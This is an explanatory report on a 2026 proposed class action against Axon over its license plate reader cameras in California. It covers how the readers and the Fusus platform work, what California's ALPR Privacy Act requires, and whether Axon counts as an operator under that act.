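# The 2026 class action against Axon over license plate reader data in California

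## How do license plate readers work, and what does Axon sell?

On November 3, 2026, drivers filed a proposed class action against Axon Enterprise in federal court in San Francisco. In a proposed class action, a few people sue on behalf of a larger group, but a judge has not yet decided whether the suit may proceed for that group. According to *Miljontals bilister registrerade av AI-kameror* (Stenlund, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report, the drivers allege that Axon's AI-based license plate readers collected and stored data on millions of California drivers in breach of a state privacy law.

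An automated license plate reader (ALPR) is a camera with software that turns pictures of passing license plates into searchable text with a time and place. In California's statute, the R stands for "recognition" instead of "reader", and Axon uses both words. Police departments want these cameras to alert them when a wanted car goes by and to let them look up later where a car has been. The system needs the data for only a few seconds to send an alert, but to allow later lookups it has to keep records of every car that passed, since nobody knows beforehand which one will matter.

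### From a passing car to a stored record

Axon sells a fixed roadside camera called the Outpost. Two company documents describe most of what happens when a car drives past one: the camera's user guide, Axon (2025), and written testimony that Axon's chief legal officer sent to Kentucky legislators, Axon (2026).

The camera runs continuously and captures an image of every vehicle and license plate it detects. Axon advertises capture across several lanes, day and night, at highway speeds.

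Software then locates the plate in an image that may also contain bumper stickers, road signs and the lettering on a truck. Next it converts the plate's characters to text and identifies the state that issued it. Both steps normally use machine learning, in which engineers train a program on many example images instead of writing a rule for every font and viewing angle. Axon's devices read plates on a built-in processor. The Lightpost's product manager said in a February 2026 talk at Stanford that the Outpost uses Axon's own algorithm, while the Lightpost, a related camera for streetlights, uses another company's (transcript in Stanford CodeX's *Charley Moore* (2026)).

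The software outputs a best guess at the plate and a confidence score. Axon's *Detailed Explanation of Use Case*, written for agencies that let the company study reading errors, lists the fields for each read, which include the text, the state, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and measures of blur and brightness. In the document's sample entry, the software has read half a plate as 35AM with a confidence score of 0.99, and the customer has corrected it to 3SAM. The values are only illustrations, but they show how a high score can accompany a wrong read. The sample also records the plate's pattern of letters and digits, which has a letter in second place, so a 5 there could not have been right.

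The system also uses machine learning to describe the car itself. Axon calls this vehicle attribute recognition, and its *Responsible intelligence in policing* lists make, model and color among the attributes. These help when a witness remembers a blue pickup but not its plate. The Kentucky testimony leaves them out, although Axon markets them for the same cameras. The testimony lists the contents of a read (one record made when a reader captures one plate at one time and place) as the plate number, the issuing state, an image of the vehicle and plate, and when and where the camera captured it.

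The system attaches the time and location to the image without using AI. The Outpost, a pole-mounted camera, immediately sends its detections over a cellular connection to Fusus, Axon's platform for live police data. It deletes its temporary images after a successful upload, so the lasting record is in the cloud. If the connection drops, the camera keeps reading plates while it tries to reconnect.

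Software then compares each read with one or more hotlists, which are lists of wanted plates, and alerts police if it finds a match. A hotlist may come from the National Crime Information Center, the FBI's database of stolen property and wanted people, or from the agency's own open cases. This step only compares text, so any mistake in reading the plate carries over. Axon says that alerts are for a person to review and that the system takes no enforcement action by itself.

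*General Knowledge*, an LCSO guide to the software in patrol cars, describes how officers review hits. An officer can mark a hit as an incorrect read, mark it as the right characters from the wrong state, or dismiss it, in which case the log keeps it as an unconfirmed hit. The guide advises officers to "Trust but verify before acting!" It also says that they can mute most hotlist alerts, and that data collection continues in the background when they do.

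The system stores reads even of cars that match no hotlist, which is nearly all of them. Axon confirms this indirectly in its testimony by telling agencies that they can choose a shorter storage period for reads that never match.

### From stored reads to a record of movements

One read shows that a car was at one corner at one moment. To get a record of the car's movements, an officer searches the database for every read of its plate, and the software lists them in order of time. This requires no further AI. How much the record reveals depends on the number and location of cameras and how long the agency keeps the data. Moore, the product manager, said at Stanford that Axon had run pilots with as few as four cameras, placed to cover the entrances and exits of a city, and that other agencies deploy 50 or many more. Four cameras at the city limits can show when a car came and left, while 50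 spread through the streets can begin to show which neighborhoods it visits and on what days.

Moore also described a case from the Lightpost trial program. A driver hit another car and sped off, and the victims gave officers a picture of the vehicle with a legible plate. The officers put the plate on a hotlist so that the next camera to read it would alert them. They confirmed the collision using a city traffic camera that already fed into Fusus. They then searched the stored reads for every place where Lightpost cameras had captured the car. The search pointed them to the nearest location, where another traffic camera showed the car turning into a parking lot, and the department sent officers there. Police made the arrest 20 minutes after the first call and recovered $80,000 worth of drugs.

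The vendor chose this case as a showcase, so it is weak evidence of how often searches go this well, but it does show how the system works. The backward search worked because the cameras had stored reads of the car before anyone suspected its driver.

Stored reads also allow more complex searches. The brochure *Vigilant VehicleManager*, from Axon's rival Motorola Solutions, advertises a search for a plate that appears near several burglaries and a "convoy analysis" that identifies vehicles travelling together. These features show what is possible with any large enough store of plates, times and places, but the brochure is not evidence that Axon's products have them.

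Axon's statements about tracking movements seem to conflict. In its Kentucky testimony, Axon said that ALPR is not used "to build a profile of a person's movements". But the page for its webinar *ALPR beyond the plate read* lists "vehicle movement history visualization" among the things customers get, and in an Axon marketing story about a missing child, the system pulls a car's "path of travel" and sends it to officers. These statements can be consistent if the testimony is about people and the marketing is about cars. There is some basis for that distinction, since in Moore's case the driver was not the registered owner, and it took video to tie the driver to the crash. But many cars have one or two regular drivers, and police can look up an owner from a plate, so a car's history will often show a person's movements too.

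### Axon and its three readers

Axon, based in Scottsdale, Arizona, began as TASER International, the maker of the Taser stun weapon. It started selling body cameras in 2009. Police must store and log the footage and hand it to prosecutors, and Axon built a software business around those tasks, based on its cloud service Axon Evidence (also known as Evidence.com). In late 2025 analysts expected revenue of $2.7 billion for the year and more than $3 billion for 2026, according to Covering Companies' *Axon trades tasers for tech in software and AI push* (2025). In 2022, according to the same article, most of Axon's independent AI ethics board resigned after the company announced plans to put Tasers on drones.

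Axon introduced plate reading with Fleet 3, a camera system for patrol cars. Axon (2021) announced on June 30, 2021 that it had begun shipping the system, and advertised "up to 8X or more the plate reads" at the same price as traditional systems. One of the cameras is for plates, and Axon says it records in 4K resolution and covers three lanes of traffic. Government Fleet reported that when Axon first presented Fleet 3, a year before deployment, it spoke of using AI to make plate reading "affordable for every patrol". Older systems had been expensive enough that a department might equip only some of its cars. With Fleet 3, any patrol car could collect reads on its ordinary rounds.

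Axon added fixed cameras later, announcing the Outpost and the Lightpost on April 22, 2025 (Axon, 2025). The Outpost is a weatherproof unit that runs on a solar panel or mains power and can last up to three days without sun. It can be mounted on a pole, building, trailer or tree. It reads plates and streams live video, which authorized Fusus users can open remotely at any time. The video has its own sensor, so plate reading continues while someone is watching. A ring of lights on the housing can alert passers-by to the camera, but it stays dark during normal operation unless the agency turns on a setting Axon calls "community visibility".

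The Lightpost draws power from a streetlight. Axon developed it with Ubicquia, which makes streetlight equipment, and Moore dated its launch to December 2025. A product notice, *Axon Lightpost* (2025), says the device can be installed in minutes, with no new poles or trenches. Like the Outpost, the Lightpost offers plate reading, vehicle attributes and live video. Agencies buy the hardware under a five-year contract and pay for the service annually.

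Axon has gained customers from Flock Safety, the best-known company in the field. Flock advertises more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states and over 20 billion vehicle scans a month, figures that the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism (2026) quoted in a letter to Axon. 404 Media's *Cities Are Ditching Flock, Immediately Replacing It With Axon License Plate Readers* reports, based on local news and government documents, that a handful of cities dropped Flock after reports that its network had been misused, and immediately installed Axon equipment. The article also notes that a camera on an existing streetlamp blends in well with its surroundings. The plaintiffs say Axon has more than 1,000 cameras in California, some beside busy roads and others in police cars.

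### Axon Evidence and Fusus

The cameras work with two software products, Axon Evidence and Fusus. Agencies use Axon Evidence to store body camera video and other records, and to manage their Outposts by checking whether a camera is online, changing its settings or updating its software. Fusus is the live system, where reads and alerts arrive and officers run searches.

According to the Kentucky testimony, plate data is stored in a government cloud region that the agency chooses, in an environment separate from those of other agencies, and is encrypted in transit and at rest. Axon adds that its staff have no standing access and can get in only for a support request that the agency starts. Whether this arrangement makes the police or Axon responsible for the data under California law is contested. The plaintiffs say Axon uses Fusus and Axon Evidence to combine plate data with information from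 other sources, according to IBTimes UK's *Axon Sued for Allegedly Collecting Data on Millions of California Drivers* (2026).

Fusus was founded as an independent company around 2019. It became Axon's partner in 2022, and Axon acquired it in 2024. Fusus is a platform for real-time crime centers, where police watch and search many sources of information at once. The New York City Police Department opened the first center in 2005. A center can be a room full of screens or, as Moore pointed out, a single laptop.

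Fusus relies on a palm-sized box called the "core". It plugs into the network of an existing camera system and receives video from any brand of camera through a standard streaming protocol. The core can also run AI analysis on that video, even if the camera is too old to do so itself. According to a memorandum that 404 Media obtained, the product "puts a brain into every camera connected with the system".

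Police can view video from cameras they don't own. Each agency that signs up receives a number of cores, which it can give free to local businesses such as gas stations and convenience stores. The owner signs a memorandum of understanding that sets out when police may look at the video. Officers can then open the feed when the business calls, without having to ask for a recording. A product card from Axon (2024) lists doorbell cameras, workplaces, public transport, aircraft video, ambulances, and both roadside and in-car plate readers as possible sources. A given city will have connected only some of these, and Moore said that the choice depends on the agency and its budget.

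Fusus can search this video by description as well as by plate. Axon's examples include searching for a person with a white top, a blue bottom and a bag, or for a vehicle by manufacturer, model and color. A user can also save a description and get an alert whenever any camera in a chosen area picks up a match. This works much like a hotlist but doesn't require a plate, so it can include pedestrians.

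*Surveillance Profits and the Police* (2026), from the ACLU, a civil liberties group, describes Axon, Flock and Motorola as competing to become the general platform on which a police department runs, with the real-time crime center as the model. Axon's description of Fusus as a "single pane of glass" for many technologies is consistent with that reading. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told 48 Hills that Axon bought Fusus to extend police surveillance through as many private cameras as possible. That is a claim about motive, though the free cores for businesses lend it some support.

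*The Axon Police State*, McCray Jones's 2026 essay for the ACLU of Wisconsin, imagines someone who drives past a plate reader on the way to a demonstration, walks by shop cameras and comes into view of a police drone. It argues that the combined records could reconstruct the person's whole day. Axon's documents show that the feeds come together in one place and that software can search them. They do not show that any department has assembled such a record of an ordinary person, and McCray Jones presents it as a possibility. The essay also claims that Axon can use AI to predict a person's future movements, but it cites no source for this, and neither the Outpost manual nor the Kentucky testimony describes such a function.

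### Retention, search limits and faces

According to Axon's testimony, each agency sets how long its plate data is kept and can keep reads longer if they belong to an open case, and the system automatically deletes the rest when the period ends. The system records deletions in a log that the agency can review and nobody can alter.

Minnesota Security Consortium's *Robbinsdale Police Department 2026 ALPR Audit (AXON System)* (2026), an outside audit of 11 mobile Axon readers used by a police department near Minneapolis, found a system-wide default retention period of 30 days, "set by the manufacturer." An agency may change the default, but a busy department may never do so. Thirty days was also the longest period the auditor would accept under Minnesota law, so the audit doesn't establish what Axon's default is in California. The Senate subcommittee's letter of September 2, 2026 asked Axon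 for the default for each kind of data, the longest period a customer can choose, and how many customers go beyond the default.

In August 2026, Axon's competitor Flock Safety announced in *Flock guardrails address LPR privacy concerns and police transparency* that it was cutting its default retention period from 30 days to 7, saying that over 90% of searches without a full plate happen within a week. When Axon first presented Fleet 3, it said it would work with communities on controls such as maximum retention periods. The 2026 testimony does not mention a maximum.

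Axon says that a user must enter a reason and select a category of offense to run a search, and that a search outside the categories the agency permits returns no data. The system logs every search. For *Is Your City Using Axon License Plate Cameras?*, Cox (2026) obtained activity reports from six agencies, none of them in California, that show the officer's name and badge number, the plate and the stated reason. Other reports track data sharing and changes to hotlists. The logs are well documented, but it is less clear how reliable the stated reasons are, since an officer must fill in the field but could enter something untrue. The subcommittee asked whether Axon checks the entry against any outside record and whether a supervisor must approve it.

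Axon has made two statements about facial recognition, one about its plate readers and one about Fusus. In the Kentucky testimony, Axon said that its plate readers read "license plates, not faces" and that the cameras do not record or analyze faces or anything else that would identify the people in a car. At Stanford, Moore said that Axon "does not do facial recognition today" in Fusus, and that the software describes people by things like shirt color, shoes and pants. The word "today" does not rule out adding facial recognition later, and Moore did not address Axon's other products.

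The claim that the cameras capture no facial images is harder to reconcile with the hardware than the claim that they do not recognize faces. An Outpost streams live video of a street, which can include people's faces. King (2026), in *ACLU California and EFF Ask California Supreme Court to Recognize the Harm*, writes that plate readers often capture images of drivers and occupants, though this statement describes the technology in general and is not based on a test of Axon's cameras. Capturing a face is different from using software to identify the person, and Axon's denial is clearest about the software. The Senate letter covered both issues, requesting a list of every category of data the devices capture, including any biometric identifier, and a detailed account of whether Axon can track individuals biometrically.

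## What does the lawsuit against Axon allege and demand?

The drivers mainly accuse Axon of not telling the public what it does with their plate data. California's ALPR Privacy Act, which the legislature passed as SB 34 in 2015, requires those who run or use plate reader systems to publish a usage and privacy policy explaining how they collect, use, share, secure and delete the data. According to IBTimes UK, the plaintiffs allege that Axon failed to publish such a policy. Stenlund describes the allegation as a failure to disclose how Axon collects, uses and shares the information. Both versions of the claim depend on the act applying to Axon and not only to the police departments that buy its cameras, which Axon may well dispute.

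It is unclear from these accounts whether the drivers allege that Axon published no policy or that it published an inadequate one, although the IBTimes UK wording suggests the former. Axon could rebut a claim that no policy exists by producing one and showing when it went online. To assess a claim that the policy was inadequate, a judge would have to compare its text with the topics listed in the statute.

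Axon's testimony to Kentucky legislators covers the storage, access and deletion of plate reader data, and its user guide for customers explains how the Outpost handles images. Given those audiences, neither is obviously a policy for California drivers. The Senate subcommittee's questions to Axon, two months before the suit, suggest that at least some of the information was hard to find, but they are not evidence that Axon broke California law.

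### The facts alleged

According to Stenlund, the plaintiffs describe Axon's more than 1,000 California cameras as an extensive surveillance infrastructure that the public can hardly avoid. The patrol car cameras support that argument because a driver might learn where the fixed cameras are and drive around them, but can't plan a route around cameras that move.

The claim that this network recorded millions of drivers is plausible. Flock's advertised figures work out to roughly 170,000 scans per camera per month. At that rate, 1,000 cameras would make about 170 million scans a month. This is only a rough check, because Axon's cameras may scan less traffic than Flock's and many scans would be of the same cars. But even if the total were far lower, the cameras would probably capture millions of different cars over a few years.

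The allegation that Axon combines plate data with other information through Fusus and Axon Evidence could help the plaintiffs. If Axon's own platforms store and combine the data, the company would have a harder time presenting itself as just a camera seller. The allegation also makes the missing policy look more serious, because a driver who notices a camera on a pole cannot tell what other records the police can search alongside the plate data.

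### Does the suit allege illegal sharing?

As Stenlund describes it, the case is based on the claim that Axon failed to disclose how it shares data. That failure would not by itself mean that Axon shared data unlawfully, and the account mentions no allegation that it passed data to federal agencies or to police in other states.

That sets it apart from other recent suits over plate readers. The drivers' law firm, Gibbs Mura, has also sued Motorola, whose plate reader data may have gone illegally to federal or out-of-state police, according to the firm's *Motorola License Plate Reader (ALPR) Privacy Lawsuit*. The firm makes a similar allegation against Flock. In *Rojas v. Motorola Solutions*, filed in May 2026, drivers allege both unlawful sharing and a lack of legally required safeguards, according to *Class Action Lawsuit Claims Motorola Solutions License Plate Readers Violate California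 Privacy*.

A claim about disclosure should be easier to prove than one about sharing, because the plaintiffs need to show what Axon did or did not publish. A sharing claim usually depends on search logs that the company or the police hold. But it may be harder to show how a missing document injured anyone.

Stenlund refers only to the state's privacy legislation, but the complaint may also contain claims that the press did not report. According to Courthouse News, the drivers in the Flock case also sued for negligence, invasion of privacy, intrusion upon seclusion (prying into someone's private affairs) and violations of California's Unfair Competition Law. The same firm could have made some of these claims against Axon.

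### The plaintiffs, their lawyers and the proposed class

Gibbs Mura, a firm based in Oakland, lists the Axon suit among its current cases on its web page *Flock Safety License Plate Reader Cameras Lawsuit*. DeFlock The USA, a site that campaigns against plate readers, also names the firm in *Class Action Hits Axon Over License Plate Surveillance Tech* (2026), citing the National Law Review. The firm's Flock page lists four members of its privacy team, David Berger, Kate Walford, Eileen Epstein Carney and Aaron Blumenthal, but does not identify who is working on the Axon case.

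Stenlund does not give the case number or name the plaintiffs or the judge. Those details would be in the docket, the court's list of filings in the case. The Northern District of California's *Recently Filed Case Documents* page covers only the last seven days and refers readers to PACER, the federal courts' online records system, for older filings.

Stenlund reports that the proposed class consists of drivers whose plates were captured and whose data Axon's systems have processed or stored since 2023. The reports do not explain the starting year, but it may come from a legal deadline. On its Flock page, Gibbs Mura tells drivers they have three years from a violation to file a claim, and three years before the Axon filing is November 2023. Axon began shipping Fleet 3 in 2021, so the class would exclude drivers whom its patrol car cameras recorded only in the first couple of years.

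The class may include drivers whom Axon's own cameras never recorded. The reported definition refers to data in Axon's systems, and Axon's 2024 product card for Fusus listed roadside plate readers as a possible source. Axon's own plate readers were all in police cars for more than a year of the class period, and it did not announce its roadside reader, the Outpost, until April 2025, so the card presumably meant other companies' cameras. If the complaint covers data from those cameras too, the class could be much larger than the figure of 1,000 cameras suggests.

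### Damages and an injunction

The plaintiffs want more than $5 million in damages. That figure is probably a minimum rather than an estimate of the total, because federal law generally requires more than that amount for a class action of this kind. Stenlund does not say how much they want for each driver.

The plaintiffs also want an injunction, a court order that would bar Axon from handling the data in ways they call unlawful. Its effect would depend on what the judge found unlawful. If the only violation were a missing policy, Axon might be able to comply by publishing one, and the cameras could keep running. The plaintiffs could instead ask the judge to stop Axon from collecting or storing plate data until it complied. That would be far more disruptive because police departments that use the cameras would lose new plate reads, stored reads or both.

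### Axon's response and the next steps in court

Axon had not commented on the allegations when Stenlund's article appeared on November 5. In August, before the suit, FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona police cancel Flock contracts over data misuse* (2026) reported that Axon was building AI tools to prevent misuse of its plate readers. Such tools might catch improper searches by officers, but they would not address a claim that the company failed to publish a policy.

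In its defense, Axon could use its Kentucky testimony about agencies' control over retention and staff access to argue that the police run the systems and must give the public any policy the law requires.

Early press coverage mentions no step in the case after the filing. A defendant in federal court normally has 21 days to respond after receiving the complaint and summons. The plaintiffs have 90 days, until early February 2027, to deliver these papers. If Axon agrees to skip formal delivery, it gets 60 days from the plaintiffs' request, so its response would not be due before January. It would therefore be normal for Axon to have filed nothing by early December.

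When Axon responds, it can answer the allegations one by one or file a motion to dismiss. Such a motion asks the judge to end the case early, either because the complaint states no valid claim even if everything in it is true, or because the court lacks the power to hear it.

The plaintiffs may also revise their complaint. Gibbs Mura filed amended complaints against Flock in April 2026 and Motorola in July. If it amends the Axon complaint, it could add claims about data sharing or other violations that the first reports do not mention.

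## What does California's license plate reader law require?

The ALPR Privacy Act allows police and companies to collect plate data on anyone who drives past their cameras, but they must secure the data, publish a policy on how they handle it, and log who looks it up. The act puts few direct limits on what they do with the data. Most of the limits come from the policy that each organization writes for itself, so an organization without a policy has few limits on how it uses the data.

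### Why the legislature passed SB 34

Before 2015, California had privacy rules for the Highway Patrol and toll agencies, but no rules specific to plate readers for local police or private companies. State Senator Jerry Hill wrote SB 34 to change that, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bill Analysis* (2015).

Few local governments had written their own rules. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Bill Analysis* (2015) cites an ACLU survey of 60 cities and 58 counties, which found that 57 of these local governments had plate readers. Of those 57, only 16 had a public policy on using them, and eight had held hearings with public input before deploying them.

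Meanwhile the databases were growing. The Senate Rules Committee's *Bill Analysis* (2015) mentions one with 100 million scans for northern California police, one with 49 million for San Diego police, and one with more than a billion for private customers such as insurers and collections agencies. The ACLU estimated that about 1% of the data produced a hit. Axon now says its Fleet 3 patrol car cameras alone have read more than 8.1 billion plates.

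The Judiciary Committee's staff worried that stored reads could reveal a driver's movements much as a GPS tracker does. They quoted Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion in *United States v. Jones* (2012), a case about a tracker police had attached to a car. Sotomayor wrote that people who know the government may be watching are less free to speak and associate. The staff also worried about leaks. In 2013, the Boston police had accidentally released unencrypted records on 40,000 vehicles in answer to a public records request.

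Hill did not want to end the use of plate readers. In a statement supporting the bill, the senator called them a useful part of modern policing and said they had helped the Sacramento County Sheriff's Department locate 495 stolen vehicles in its first 30 days with the technology.

Stricter proposals had already failed. A 2011 bill would have restricted how private companies kept, used and sold plate data. Hill's own 2014 bill would have let police and companies keep only the plate number, time and place. SB 34 had neither limit, and the Senate Rules Committee's analysis described its privacy protections as "minimal". No group had registered opposition by the final vote. The Assembly passed the bill 71 to 5, and the governor signed it on October 6, 2015, according to the California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2015).

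The legislature was thinking about companies as well as police. The Senate Rules Committee's analysis describes the bill's main focus as regulating "businesses and agencies which currently do not have any policies" on plate data. The Judiciary staff also quoted a 2012 news article about Vigilant, a private company whose database police could search. The article said Vigilant offered police "a loophole" because the privacy rules for police databases did not apply to the company. The drivers can cite this history to argue that the act covers vendors. But the comparison may not help them much, because Vigilant had built its own national database, whereas Axon says it only holds data for police.

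### What operators and end-users must do

The act places its main duties on ALPR operators, who run a plate reader system, and ALPR end-users, who access or use one. Either can be a company or a public agency, and a police department could be both. Toll agencies and a few others are exempt. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1798.90.5* defines the system as a "searchable computerized database" produced by cameras and their software, so an officer can use a system without operating a camera. The bill as introduced also counted anyone who "stores or maintains" plate data as an operator, but the final definition does not, which may help Axon.

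An operator must first maintain reasonable security, with operational, administrative, technical and physical safeguards. It must also implement a usage and privacy policy. Under the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1798.90.51*, the operator has to make the policy available to the public in writing and, if it has a website, post the policy conspicuously there. The Assembly committee's analysis and FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* set out what the policy must contain:

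1. The authorized purposes for using the system and collecting the data.
2. The job titles or other designations of the employees and contractors who may use the system or see the data, and the training they need.
3. How the operator will monitor the system for security and compliance with privacy laws.
4. The purposes of, process for, and restrictions on selling, sharing or transferring the data.
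5. The title of the system's official custodian or owner, who is responsible for carrying out these duties.
6. The measures for keeping the data accurate and correcting errors.
7. How long the operator will keep the data, and how it will decide whether and when to destroy it.

An operator that looks up plate data, or lets others do so, must also keep a record of each access. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1798.90.52* lists the minimum contents: the date and time, the plate number or other search terms, the person's username and organization, and the purpose. The section does not require anyone to publish these records.

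The same section says the operator must require people to use the data only for purposes its policy authorizes. An operator without a policy could hardly comply, because it would have no list of purposes to enforce. So if Axon is an operator and has no policy, the drivers could argue that it broke two sections of the act.

End-users have the same security duty as operators and must publish their own policy. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1798.90.53*, that policy covers access, use and sharing, but not collection. It must address much the same seven topics, and the Assembly committee's analysis also lists a process for periodic audits. Only operators must log each access.

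The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation, for example, is an end-user that subscribes to a plate reader system. Its *Subscription-Based Automated License Plate Reader System Usage and Privacy Policy* makes designated administrators responsible for compliance and bans searches for immigration enforcement or for investigations of reproductive health.

Public agencies must also let the public comment at a regular public meeting before starting a plate reader program. They may not sell, share or transfer plate data except to another public agency. The act defines a public agency as the state, a city or a county, or one of their agencies or subdivisions. It does not mention federal agencies or those of other states, so a California police department that shares data with them may well break this rule.

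Data hosting does not count as sharing, according to FindLaw's copy of section 1798.90.55, so a police department can store its license plate data in Axon's cloud without breaking the section's rule on sharing. The exception applies only "for purposes of this section", so it protects the department from a claim that it shared data with Axon but does not by itself free Axon from an operator's duties.

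SB 34 also added plate data to the state's data breach law, which requires organizations to notify people when someone obtains their unencrypted information without permission. SB 34 lets individuals sue over knowing violations that harm them, and the drivers are suing Axon under that provision.

### What the law leaves open

The act sets no maximum retention period. An operator must say how long it keeps plate data, but it could choose 30 days or ten years. *California Vehicle Code 2413* limits the California Highway Patrol to 60 days, except for data used as evidence or in felony investigations. The Judiciary Committee's staff pointed out the missing maximum in April 2015, six months before the bill became law. A later bill on retention failed in a Senate committee in 2023, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1463* (2023).

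The act does not define "authorized purposes" either, so each organization decides which purposes to authorize. A policy that allowed searches for "any lawful police purpose" might meet the requirement while ruling out very little. A judge could find that such a policy fails to keep the use of plate data "consistent with respect for individuals' privacy and civil liberties", as the act also requires, but that wording is vague too. The prison agency cites other California laws for its bans on immigration and reproductive health searches.

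Private companies can share data more freely than public agencies. The law bars only public agencies from sharing data outside government, though a private operator must explain in its policy how and why it sells or transfers data. The Judiciary staff noted that the bill did not restrict using the data for marketing, although toll agencies already faced limits on using drivers' data that way.

Other terms are open to argument because the definitions section does not define "reasonable" security or posting a policy "conspicuously". If Axon turned out to have a policy several clicks away from its home page, the parties could dispute whether it was posted conspicuously.

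The operator's duties do not seem to have changed since 2015. Counsel Stack's *California § 1798.90.51*, a 2026 copy of the section, lists only the original enactment in its history. The same rules would therefore apply to the whole period the lawsuit covers, from 2023 onward.

### Has Axon published a policy?

Six web searches found no Axon policy under the California law. This is weak evidence because the searches did not cover the legal pages on Axon's website or archived versions of the site. Axon may have a policy now or may have had one earlier.

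Axon does have a general privacy policy for its cloud services. A contract with the City of Santa Ana applies that policy to the city's use of Axon's cloud. The policy's definition of customer content includes data "uploaded into, ingested by, or created in" a customer's part of the service, according to a June 2026 Axon document about the outside companies that process data for Axon. That definition seems broad enough to include plate reads.

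Axon could therefore argue that the general policy is the policy the act requires, because the act lists what a policy must contain but does not clearly call for a separate document for plate readers. The argument would work only if the general policy contained all seven items. A document written for every kind of police record might well omit some, such as how Axon corrects misread plates.

Of Axon's other public documents, its Kentucky testimony is the closest to a plate reader policy, so it gives some idea of what Axon would have to add.

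The testimony covers sharing in detail. Axon says that sharing between agencies is off by default and that both agencies must agree to it. It also says that the receiving agency cannot pass the data on, that the agency that owns the data can revoke access at any time, and that federal accounts cannot take part. The testimony is also fairly complete on monitoring. It describes audit logs and lists the outside security standards that Axon's systems meet.

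Axon's policy only partly covers purposes and retention. Axon says that it does not use plate data for marketing, unrelated analysis or product development without an agency's written consent. But the policy does not list the purposes for which police may search, because each agency chooses its permitted categories of offense. It also gives no retention period, because each agency sets its own. Axon could still publish its default period and the range that customers can choose from, even if it has no single period to disclose.

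The testimony says much less about the other items. It gives no job titles or training requirements for the people who can see the data. It calls Axon a "processor and custodian" but does not give the title of an official custodian. On accuracy, it mentions human review of alerts but not how anyone corrects a misread plate. Axon's document on reading errors comes closer to explaining this, but the company wrote it for police agencies, not drivers.

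The testimony dates from September 1, 2026. Even if it had covered every item and Axon had posted it on its website that day, it would have come too late to inform drivers during most of the period since 2023.

Axon says in the testimony that its access log records the user, the action, the time and, "when configured", the stated reason. California requires an operator to record the purpose of every access, so an agency that left the reason out of its log might violate the act. Axon also says that users must enter a reason to search, so perhaps the system always requires one but lets the agency decide whether to log it.

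Axon seems to regard publication as the police's job. According to Stanford CodeX's summary of Moore's talk, agreements and local retention laws govern privacy compliance. Axon offers agencies an optional online portal where they can post their retention policy, usage figures and sharing partners, which could help them meet their own duties under the act. But an operator has to post its policy on its own website, so if Axon is an operator, a page on a police department's site would not be enough.

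Several other companies in the industry have published policies. The policy of Vigilant Solutions (2023), which Motorola now owns, opens almost identically to the *California ALPR Privacy Policy* of Digital Recognition Network (DRN), a Vigilant affiliate that collects plate reads from cameras on repossession agents' cars. Flock Safety, whose business is closer to Axon's, names its chief technology officer as official custodian and tells users to check the computer's reading of a plate before acting on it.

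FlashParking's *Automated License Plate Recognition Policy* may be the most useful comparison. The company says that it mainly sells equipment and services but is publishing the information in case it does operate a plate reader system in California. So a vendor can post a policy without conceding that the act applies to it. These examples suggest that Axon could have complied easily, though they do not show that it had to.

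Before Fleet 3 went on sale, Axon's AI ethics board observed in a 2019 report, posted on the Policing Project's website, that police departments did not always make their plate reader policies public. The board called for immediate regulation, including self-regulation by the industry.

If Axon is an operator and has no policy, a recent ruling supports the drivers. In *Bartholomew v. Parking Concepts*, decided in February 2026, a California appeals court held that a parking garage's alleged failure to display a plate reader policy to the public was enough to claim a violation of the act, according to McGuireWoods' *California's Automated License Plate Recognition Law Draws Increased Litigation Exposure* (2026). The court ruled only on whether the complaint was adequate, not on whether the garage had broken the law. The California Supreme Court declined to review the case in May.

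If Axon has a policy, the drivers could still argue that the company doesn't follow it. A plaintiff made a similar argument against DRN, whose policy contained all seven items, claiming that DRN had written it only "to pay lip service to privacy laws", according to Coblentz's *California Court Clarifies Standing Under the States ALPR Law* (2026). The act requires an operator to "implement" its policy, so publishing one and ignoring it may be a violation. But to prove that against Axon, the drivers would need evidence of how its staff and customers handle plate data, which is much harder to get than evidence that its website has no policy.

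## Is Axon legally responsible for cameras that police use?

The ALPR Privacy Act applies to Axon only if the company is an ALPR operator or end-user. If it is neither, it had no duty to publish a policy, and the drivers' main claim fails. The drivers would then have to look for a policy from the police departments that buy Axon's cameras.

### What the act means by "operates"

The California Legislature's *2023 California Code* (2023) defines an operator as "a person that operates an ALPR system". Its *California § 1798.90.5* (2015) defines an end-user as "a person that accesses or uses an ALPR system".

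The act does not define "operates", but it defines the system as a searchable database, not as the cameras. In Public.Law's copy, that database is one "resulting from the operation of one or more mobile or fixed cameras" combined with plate-reading software. The drivers can argue that whoever runs the database operates the system. Axon can answer that the database comes from running cameras, which the police do.

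The drivers' reading seems closer to the text, because the cameras appear in the definition only as the source of the database. But "running a database" is ambiguous too. It could mean maintaining the servers and software, which Axon does, or deciding what goes in and who may look at it, which Axon says its customers do.

The definition does not limit a system to one operator, so the drivers can concede that the police are operators and still argue that Axon is one too.

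### Why Axon might be an operator

Axon supplies nearly everything between the camera and the officer's screen. Its platform receives each license plate read, stores it, checks it against hotlists and returns search results. A police department can move a camera or change a setting, but it could not search its reads if Axon shut down the service.

The act requires an operator that "accesses or provides access to ALPR information" to keep a log, according to Public.Law's copy of the section. That wording could describe a company that sells police a search tool, but it could also describe a police department that lets a neighboring department search its plate reads. It therefore helps the drivers but doesn't settle whether Axon is responsible.

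Axon also connects agencies to each other. According to Axon's Kentucky testimony, an agency with access to another agency's data searches it where it is stored, without getting a copy. By default, the searching agency sees only plate reads that match its own hotlist.

If a police department cannot override Axon's ban on sharing with federal accounts, Axon has itself decided a question of access, although it told the legislators that the agency makes the decisions. Axon's rule that officers must enter a reason for each search raises the same problem. Safeguards like these may reassure legislators, but the drivers can use them as evidence that Axon controls how the system works.

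The drivers can also appeal to the act's purpose. In *Bartholomew*, the appeals court wrote that people have a right to know "which entities are collecting their ALPR data", as quoted by the National Law Review. A driver who reads a police department's policy may not learn that Axon holds the data. But *Bartholomew* involved a parking garage with its own camera system, and the argument is harder to make against a vendor working for the police.

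### Why the police might be the only operators

Police departments buy the cameras, choose where they go and decide which officers may search the data. An operator's policy must cover seven topics, and Axon leaves much of four to its customers: the purposes of searches, the people who may search, sharing and retention. A policy from Axon might therefore do little more than refer drivers to their local police. However, Flock and Vigilant also serve many police departments, and both have written policies.

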